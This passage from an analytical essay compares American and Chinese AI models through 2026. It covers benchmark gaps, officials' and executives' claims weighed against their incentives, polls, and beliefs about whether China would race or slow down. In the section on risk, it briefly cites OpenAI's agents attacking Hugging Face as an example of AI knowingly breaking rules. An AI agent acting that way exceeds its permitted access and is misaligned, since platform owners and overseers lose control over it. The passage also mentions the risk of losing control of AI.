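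Guesses about computing power also cause errors, because people use them to explain the gap and predict how it will change. American companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch lists GPT-5 at $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which it marks "speculative", and V4 at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, which it marks "likely". It gives no figure for many other American models.

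If CAISI is right that V4 and GPT-5 are equally capable, DeepSeek needed only about a seventh of the computing used for GPT-5. Some of that difference is unsurprising because V4 came out eight and a half months later. If the computing needed for a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the delay accounts for a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of about 2.5 could mean that DeepSeek was unusually efficient, that methods improved faster than Amodei thought, or that the estimate of GPT-5's computing is 2.5 times too high.

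Overestimating American computing can lead people to underestimate or overestimate Chinese companies. They may think that Chinese companies, short of chips, could never catch up, which is close to the mistake many Americans made before R1. Or, after seeing a Chinese model match an American one, they may decide that Chinese engineers are several times more efficient than they really are.

### Measurements from October to December 2026

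On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more non-public tests.

The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?") that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, down from fourth on the previous version of the index.

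Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28 per cent below the leader, but that figure is not comparable with October's 3 per cent because the two come from different measures. The model's fall in rank is better evidence, although new American releases could also have pushed it down the list. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can finish complex work by itself. Qi also thinks they exposed a difference that older benchmarks had missed. CAISI's April results for V4 are consistent with this, since V4 fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose tasks were not public.

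Estimates of China's lag in months had also grown by then. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already given a range of 3 to 12 months in a report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

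Qi was unsure whether the wider gap reflected the timing of releases or a lasting change, and suspected that American companies were beginning to use their own models to build better ones. If the harder tests caused most of the fall from fourth place to twelfth, neither explanation is needed. Someone relying on the index would have believed that China was nearly level in early October and that the United States was comfortably ahead in December, partly because Artificial Analysis had changed the questions.

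## What American and Chinese officials, companies and researchers say about who is ahead

Measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models about one to eight months behind the best American ones. Public statements varied even more, from one country being ahead "by a lot" to the two being "neck and neck". These statements are the most direct public evidence of who people think is ahead, but people also make them to win money, defend a policy or fend off regulation.

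The table lists dated claims, what each speaker stood to gain, and the measurement nearest in time to each claim. Tuquero's PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (2026), gathered most of the American claims up to January 2026. Lin and Tang spoke at a summit in Beijing, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the transcript.

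| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker stood to gain | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds" behind | Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China | CAISI: best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
| 10 January 2026 | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | Alibaba was short of chips | Epoch AI: 7 months behind on average |
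| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | The gap "might still be widening" | Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, but wanted government support | Epoch AI: 7 months |
| 13–21 January 2026 | President Trump | The United States leads "by a lot" | His government had just relaxed chip controls | Epoch AI: 7 months |
| 20 January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | China is six months behind | Google competes with Chinese developers | Epoch AI: 7 months |
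| March 2026 | US intelligence agencies | The United States leads, and China is the "most capable competitor" | Congress funds the agencies | Epoch AI: 4 months for open-weight models |
| June 2026 | Chi Zhang, Alibaba Cloud | China is "100 days behind" | Alibaba Cloud sells AI to businesses | CAISI: 8 months in May, 6 in June |
| 10 June 2026 | President Trump | "By a lot" | Credit for his AI policy | CAISI: 8 months in May, 6 in June |
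| 27 July 2026 | President Trump | "Substantially" | Credit for his AI policy | Kimi K3: 1.2 to 5.3 months |
| 5 October 2026 | Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | About six months | He had served the government that first restricted chip sales | About 3 per cent in score |
| 5 October 2026 | Ylli Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project | "Neck and neck" | His think tank works on American competitiveness | About 3 per cent in score |

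### American officials and chip sellers

Trump said the US was ahead more often than anyone else did. After the January statements, he told a White House meeting in March, "We're leading everybody by a lot", according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. On 10 June, asked by a reporter about the government taking stakes in AI companies, he again said the country led China by a lot, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). In July, eleven days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, he said the US was ahead of China, according to Telangana Today's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). He repeated "by a lot" in August, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*.

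Between January and August the measured gap changed considerably, but Trump's wording hardly changed. He also uses the phrase for other technologies, calling the United States "the leader by a lot" in quantum technology in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2026), a transcript from 22 June. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how large he thinks the AI lead is. He doesn't always play down China, though. He called DeepSeek's arrival a wake-up call in 2025, and in August 2026 he said he never wanted to underestimate China, according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

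Tuquero rated the January claim "Half True" because the United States was ahead but experts put the lead at a few months. Trump may have had more than models in mind, and "by a lot" would fairly describe the much larger American lead in chips.

Some of Trump's officials sounded more worried. On 23 June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Both men could be sincere, since Bessent was talking about the future and Trump about the present. In 2023 Eric Schmidt similarly thought that China was years behind but would still win.

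The intelligence agencies were more restrained than the president. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) said the United States held "the leading position" in AI innovation but did not say how large the lead was, and warned that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages. The document is political in places, and its foreword credits Trump with "sealing" the Mexican border, but its section on AI doesn't repeat his claim of a large lead. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies gave AI far more space than in 2024 or 2025. The agencies had already said in the 2025 edition that China wanted to become the most influential AI power by 2030, so their view of Chinese aims changed little after R1.

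People who argued about chip exports tended to give estimates of the gap that suited their argument. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and warned that strict export controls could backfire. Huang, whose company lost sales because of the controls, described an even smaller gap. Three months after Sacks's remark the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who served the same president and could read the same test results, said DeepSeek trailed "far behind" while promoting CAISI's evaluation of the company.

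A claim about the gap doesn't commit the speaker to one policy. On 13 January the American government allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, with restrictions. A supporter of the decision could argue that the American lead was large enough to make the sales safe, or that China was so close behind that the ban had failed.

Estimates were closer together among people who gave a number and had less at stake. Hassabis put the gap at six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said that a Chinese company usually matches the best new American model within six to 18 months of its release. Both estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months.

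### How opinion moved after Kimi K3

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, said America's commanding lead was "gone". Until then, American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* German broadcaster DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said China's lag had shrunk from up to five years to a few months.

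This resembles the reaction to R1 eighteen months earlier. K3 had narrowed the gap, but independent indexes still put it one to five months behind, and government testers soon found it much weaker at hacking. Another Axios article, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), warned on the day of release that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability.

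By October, the American estimate had returned to about where it was before K3. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that at a Harvard forum, Sullivan, who advised President Joe Biden on national security, put the lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so". Bajraktari, who had run a national commission on AI, called the race "neck and neck" but agreed that American models were still ahead, so the two differed mostly in emphasis. Bajraktari wanted the United States to be more aggressive in building a shared technology system with its allies, and a tight race makes that easier to argue for. Sullivan credited the lead largely to American access to advanced chips, so his estimate would also suit someone defending the chip controls.

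### The Beijing summit of January 2026

On 10 January, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company also known as Z.ai, held a summit called AGI-Next. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the speakers how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

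Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question" and said that speakers at such an event weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He thought that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that American companies were using a huge amount of theirs for next-generation research while Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent, which he called "already very optimistic".

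Press reports made Lin sound more pessimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as "less than 20 percent". That phrase is not in ChinaTalk's transcript, but the transcript is an edited translation, and the phrase may come from Lin's remark about optimism.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned in his speech that people excited about China's open models might wrongly think these models had surpassed American ones. He said the gap might really be widening, because most American models were closed and Chinese developers were releasing open models partly "to make ourselves feel good". In another translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he says only that the gap may not have narrowed. This weaker claim fits the measurements better, since Epoch AI had found no steady growth in the gap.

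Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high", because Chinese engineers quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it. He named three obstacles: China lacked advanced lithography machines for printing circuits on chips, its companies were less willing to pay for business software, and too few of its researchers took on problems that might prove impossible. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was also optimistic, pointing out that the internet started in the United States but Chinese applications such as WeChat later became world leaders.

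A China technology analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the pessimists were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This fits the timing, since China was reportedly about to decide on the imports. Li also closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for the industry, and Tang said the government could help researchers find more time for innovation.

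But the same motive should have made Yao pessimistic, since Tencent needed chips too. Zhipu also had a reason to sound strong, because it and another start-up, MiniMax, had just raised over $1 billion between them in Hong Kong. A founder whose company has just gone public doesn't normally say publicly that it may be falling further behind. Lobbying may explain why the speakers dwelt on computing power, but not why they disagreed.

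The tone was more confident on state television the same month. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, company founder Wang Qian recalled that people used to ask whether China had enough talent for such work and whether it should be done in the United States. Wang said most people now accepted that China was on a comparable level in talent and frontier research, though gaps remained in computing power and semiconductors. Chinese developers probably emphasized different sides of the same opinion to a national television audience and to a hall full of AI researchers, but the shortage of chips came up in both places.

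### What Chinese developers said later in 2026

In May, Liu Wei, who had led Tencent's work on large models, said that Chinese companies were still following methods that DeepSeek or American companies had invented. He also warned that models with similar benchmark scores could differ in real ability, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. In CAISI's tests that spring, DeepSeek's V4 did much worse on unpublished tasks than on familiar ones, which fits his warning.

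In June, Chi Zhang of Alibaba's cloud business told a Hong Kong stock exchange summit in Shenzhen that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, though still behind in computing power (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). That is a little over three months, about half of CAISI's estimate but close to Epoch AI's average for open-weight models. Zhang's figure is compatible with the one-in-five chance of leading in three to five years given by Lin, who worked for the same group, because the leader may keep improving.

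Moonshot's first public comment after releasing K3 was modest. Elon Musk had said that his company's next model, Grok 4.5, should outperform K3. Huang Zhenxin, who ran Moonshot's business sales, replied "Let's wait and see" and added that the model would keep growing (Yicai Global's *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim*). Moonshot had little need to boast, because it had already published benchmarks favorable to K3 and American headlines were publicizing the model.

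The Chinese government mostly states a goal. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says Beijing now also wants to set the rules for how the world uses AI. Because it set these goals, the government evidently doesn't think it has reached them. Like Japan's Fifth Generation plan, they show what the planners want but little about whether they expect to succeed.

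### Chinese military writers, 2020–2022

Articles in Chinese military journals have a narrower audience than a summit or a television programme. Bresnick, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. He read 130 articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022 and chose the 59 that discussed obstacles to adopting it. People from the armed forces or their academies wrote 20 of these, defence industry engineers and researchers 16, and civilian academics 12. The other 11 came from companies, a ministry or authors with no listed employer.

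Researchers at a Tsinghua laboratory wrote that China's military intelligence technology was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick says may be an overstatement. Others gave reasons for China's lag. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has no recent combat data for training its systems. Some naval records existed only on paper. Chinese companies made many kinds of sensors, but these were much worse than the best foreign ones.

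The same writers who thought China was behind in 2022 also hoped that AI might soon put it ahead. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general, had called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", the way a racing driver passes on a bend.

These articles are better evidence of sincere belief than most public statements, because the writers were addressing other specialists in Chinese and had little reason to mislead Americans. Since criticising the armed forces can damage a Chinese writer's career, Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as signs of a perceived weakness. This could overstate the pessimism, because people also recommend improving what already works. Choosing articles that discussed obstacles also favoured pessimistic ones, and the other 71 may have been more optimistic.

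Some writers also had money at stake. The one who complained about sensors was vice chairman of an industry alliance, and he wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

While Chinese specialists were writing that China was behind in military AI, some American specialists thought the United States was behind. The notes to CSET's summary of the study cite an October 2021 Financial Times article in which the Pentagon's former software chief said the United States had already lost the AI fight to China. The two sides can't both have been right about the same thing, but worrying about one's own armed forces may be part of a defence specialist's job, whatever the country's standing. The study can't show what Chinese officers thought by 2026, because the specialists it covers wrote before ChatGPT had spread and mostly before the American chip controls of October 2022.

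### How many chips China has

Chips are the one subject on which speakers from both countries agree that China is far behind, but their figures differ widely. Sullivan said that China produces only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, which would make Nvidia's output about 25 times China's. He said that smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres raise China's effective share to nearly 40 per cent, which would reduce the American advantage to about 2.5 times. Lin's range of 10 to 100 times compares the two countries' total computing power, not a year's production.

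The estimated lag depends heavily on which computing advantage is used. Under the simple formula applied earlier to DeepSeek, in which the computing needed for a given quality of model falls fourfold a year, an advantage of 2.5 times gives a lag of about 8 months, and 25 times gives about 28. Lin's range gives 20 to 40 months. Sullivan's estimate of a six-month lead corresponds to an advantage of 2 times, which is close to his figure of 2.5 but far from his figure of 25.

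None of the 2026 measurements came near 20 months. Lin may have exaggerated the shortage, but Yao's remarks at the same summit suggest another explanation. He said that once somebody has shown a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it with very few chips. A follower that doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments needs less computing than the formula implies. Copying American models by distillation would also reduce the computing needed.

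Sullivan's figures also support the export controls he once defended. If China makes 4 per cent and has access to 40, nine-tenths of its supply comes from abroad, and stricter enforcement could in principle cut that off. The January 2026 rule loosens the restrictions by letting Nvidia send China up to half as many of the chips as it sells to American customers, which could be many times China's own output if Beijing allowed the purchases. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Tuquero that export controls were the only way Washington had to slow China down.

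### Arguing from behind

American companies have often warned that China is about to take the lead when they wanted something from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

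Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI war". The Pentagon's request for AI funding had risen from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, though causes other than warnings like Wang's may explain much of that rise.

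Companies have also used this warning to argue for lighter rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

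These cases show that a warning can benefit the person who gives it, but they don't show that the person disbelieves it. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Its article discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which has campaigned for tighter chip controls with its own warnings about China. The article also reports that former CSET staff helped design the controls, so research on China's weaknesses also comes from institutions involved in the debate.

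Lobbying can also reveal what companies believe. One commentator quoted by Axios argued that American AI companies are "clearly worried", because their chief executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious threat. Companies spend money on lobbying and it can hurt their reputations, so it is better evidence of what they believe than a speech. But it shows that they fear losing customers, and a Chinese model that is six months behind can still take customers if it is 40 per cent cheaper.

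### What the public believes in 15 countries

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam (Dahlkamp, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico, 2026). Only 23 per cent of Germans saw the United States as the leader.

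The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that a "clear majority" in the 11 countries put China first. That seems too strong, since Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40%". China probably came first in some countries without a majority.

By 2026 measurements, most respondents in those 11 countries who named China were wrong about which country had the best models. They may have been thinking of something else, such as cheap, widely used applications. Admiration for China doesn't explain the result, because people trusted models from their own country most and Japanese ones next.

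Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China, which might make people there less willing to see it as the leader. If so, people's opinion of a rival's technology depends partly on their opinion of the rival. Three countries are too few to establish this, and the poll did not test it.

Polls differ on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. Public First found that 51 per cent thought the United States was ahead and 24 per cent thought China was, according to Futurism and the Chamber of Commerce. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of American adults from 22 to 28 June, 36 per cent said China was more advanced, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent said they were equal and 33 per cent weren't sure, according to Seth and Quaggin in the South China Morning Post.

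The polls still differ when "equal" and "not sure" answers are excluded. Among people who named one of the two countries, about 68 per cent chose the United States in the Public First poll and 25 per cent in Pew's. Both polls were finished before K3 came out. The questions probably made people think of different things, since one asked about leadership in capability and innovation and the other asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. A belief that reverses from one poll to another is weak, so a single poll is not a sound basis for an account of how perceived standing affects Americans.

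### How far statements are evidence of belief

A statement is evidence of a belief to the extent that the speaker would have said something else without it. Let $B$ mean that the speaker holds the belief and $s$ that the speaker makes the statement. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid s)}{P(\text{not } B \mid s)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(s \mid B)}{P(s \mid \text{not } B)}$$

Suppose a president would claim a large lead 95 per cent of the time if he believed in it and 80 per cent of the time if he didn't. An observer who thought it 50 per cent likely that he believed in the lead should raise that only to 54 per cent after hearing the claim. Now suppose a founder who has just sold shares would say he was falling behind 20 per cent of the time if he believed it and 2 per cent of the time if he didn't. An observer who again started at 50 per cent should move to 91 per cent after hearing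 him say so. If the founder also wants the government to let him buy chips, he might say it 10 per cent of the time even if he didn't believe it, and the observer should move only to 67 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they show why Trump's repeated claim is weak evidence and Tang's admission is fairly good evidence, though weaker than it first appears. The military articles are about as strong as Tang's remark. Sullivan's estimate of six months is useful because others can check it, and because a former official who wanted to alarm his audience could have given a smaller number.

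These statements don't support the idea that believing one's country is ahead or behind has a simple effect on estimates of the gap. Among people who believed their country led, some said China was "nanoseconds" behind and others said it was far behind. Among those who believed their country trailed, some put the gap at 100 days and others said it might be widening. Claims vary at least as much within each country as between the two, and a speaker's purpose often predicts the claim better than nationality does.

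In the older cases, historians could check public claims against private ones. Groves's letter to the British, the KGB's instructions to its London office and Cooper's later admission about Japan all showed what officials thought when they weren't addressing the public. No comparable evidence is available yet for the officials and executives of 2026. For now, their speeches show which beliefs about the rival were useful to express, and only statements that went against the speaker's own interests are good evidence of what the speaker believed.

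## Beliefs about whether the rival is racing and how much risk it accepts

Jake Sullivan told a Harvard forum that the American lead was about six months and that China was not currently ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, The Harvard Crimson reports. Benchmarks can show roughly how good Chinese models are, but no test measures what China's leaders want or how much danger they would accept to get it. Many Americans still believe that China would not slow down if the United States did.

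### Who holds the belief, and on what evidence

When President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason makes sense only if China would use an American slowdown to catch up.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one that binds both sides. This is a narrower claim than saying China would carry on regardless, because a government that refused permanent second place might still accept equal terms. Sullivan also took a narrower view, that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate.

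The case for the broader belief rests mostly on incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it from four assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing for it, or probably will.

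Anyone who accepts the first three will easily believe the fourth, on the assumption that any sensible government would want such a prize. That assumption is close to mirror-imaging, because Chinese leaders may not value AGI as highly as American strategists do.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure without blaming China in particular. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, instead of urging it to race.

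### What Chinese policy aims at

The most direct evidence against the belief that China is racing to build AGI came from Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, and cited the 2017 national plan and a more recent programme called "AI Plus". He acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI.

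Spending fits his account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's government has made robotics a high priority, and AI that acts in the physical world is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

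Chan attributed this pattern to Beijing's priorities and to a shortage of chips and capital. If Chinese leaders simply care more about factories than about superintelligence, having more chips won't change that, but if the shortage is holding them back, they may start racing as soon as it eases. Spending figures alone don't show whether a country is unwilling to race or lacks the resources to.

Chan's testimony also doesn't show that China would slow down. A government that mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy would lose less from a pause in frontier development, so it should find a pause easier to accept. But it might also see little reason to restrain companies whose cheap, open models are helping it reach that goal.

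Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar view of China's aims from different evidence. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many developers gave away their best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, adds that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, so it hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. The two papers share authors who oppose racing, so they count as one opinion.

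### Chinese evidence about risk

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that threatens the state and require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its AI companies, but they exempt research and development that doesn't reach the public. A company could train a very dangerous model without breaking them, so they are weak evidence about whether China would limit frontier AI development.

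Chinese officials and scientists have expressed concern about frontier AI too. In January 2025 the vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In March 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At the September summit, Xi himself called for AI to stay "under human control", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). The speakers gave up little by making these statements. The scientists' statement is the most specific, but scientists don't decide what Chinese companies build.

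Kimi K3's behaviour suggests the opposite. It attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI asked it to carry out, and a critic can fairly ask why Moonshot released a model that would help an attacker.

But weak safeguards can have causes other than a willingness to accept risk. A small company with few chips may devote its resources to capability. Moonshot may also have judged that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, and the same testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. A developer that plans to let anyone download a model may see little point in safeguards that users can remove. These were also one company's choices, so they are some evidence of how well Beijing supervises its developers, but not of how much risk Beijing would knowingly accept.

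### American evidence about risk

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies that let them change their safeguards in response to less cautious rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

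These clauses make safety depend on beliefs about rivals to different degrees. OpenAI's condition was a release, which outsiders can observe and test. Anthropic's also covered a rival that was about to cross the threshold, which a company would often have to judge by guessing about unreleased models. That leaves much more room for status distortion. A developer that felt it was falling behind would have a reason to think its rival was close to the threshold, and its policy would reward that belief.

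An American rival could trigger either clause, since neither singles out China. Kimi K3 would be a poor justification for invoking OpenAI's clause. Its safeguards were weak, but it was well below the frontier in hacking, so it may not have added enough danger to meet the condition.

A Chinese observer could also point to the behavior of American systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as an example of AI knowingly breaking rules. It also quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Their warning applied to any government in a race, including the American one.

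Chinese official documents usually accuse the United States of wanting to stay on top and keep others down. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI, a clear reference to American chip controls. A Chinese position paper of 2021 urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. These accusations differ from the American charge that Beijing would keep going even if Washington stopped. The difference may simply reflect who is ahead, since a follower has less reason to ask whether the leader would match its restraint. A Chinese writer who wanted to make the same charge against Washington could easily find supporting quotations, such as Trump's declaration in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

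### The summit of September 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Three days later, Martin argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

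Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Mills reports that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

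The two governments also described their agreement differently. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference may be only stylistic, though it fits Chan's view that Beijing is thinking about something broader and more ordinary than a superhuman machine.

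Some observers valued the modest steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

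The summit is weak evidence of whether China would slow down, because Trump did not offer to. Ten days later, Sullivan said China was not ready, but by then Trump had publicly ruled out new limits of his own. If Sullivan was right, China may have been refusing to act alone.

### How the belief could make itself true

The argument that an American belief in a race could bring one about has four premises:

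1. American leaders believe that China will race whatever they do.
2. Because they believe it, they speed up, drop safety rules or decline to negotiate.
3. Chinese leaders notice, and conclude that the United States is seeking a lead it could use to dominate them.
4. They start racing, although they would not have done so otherwise.

Operation RYAN fed on itself in a similar way, but inside one government, whereas this loop would run through two.

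Trump's reason for resisting guardrails supports the claim that beliefs about China affect policy. But American companies also compete fiercely with each other, and they would probably have built models quickly even if China had no AI industry. The belief about China can explain only the extra speed and the absence of rules the government might otherwise have imposed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that American racing changes the incentives Beijing perceives than that it changes Beijing's real incentives, and their argument depends only on the perceived ones. American officials have made it easy for Beijing to believe the United States is racing, since the White House's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

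The best evidence that China would respond to American competitive measures is a recent case in which they produced a Chinese crash programme to make chips. Chan testified that American restrictions, first on the telecoms company Huawei and then on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, shocked the Chinese state and led it to prioritise making its own chips. He compared the result to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent.

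The precedent is imperfect. China had announced plans to lead in semiconductors in 2014, so the restrictions sped up an existing effort. They also took away something China was using, which faster American research does not directly do. And a country short of chips might be unable to race to AGI even if it wanted to.

### When restraint goes unanswered

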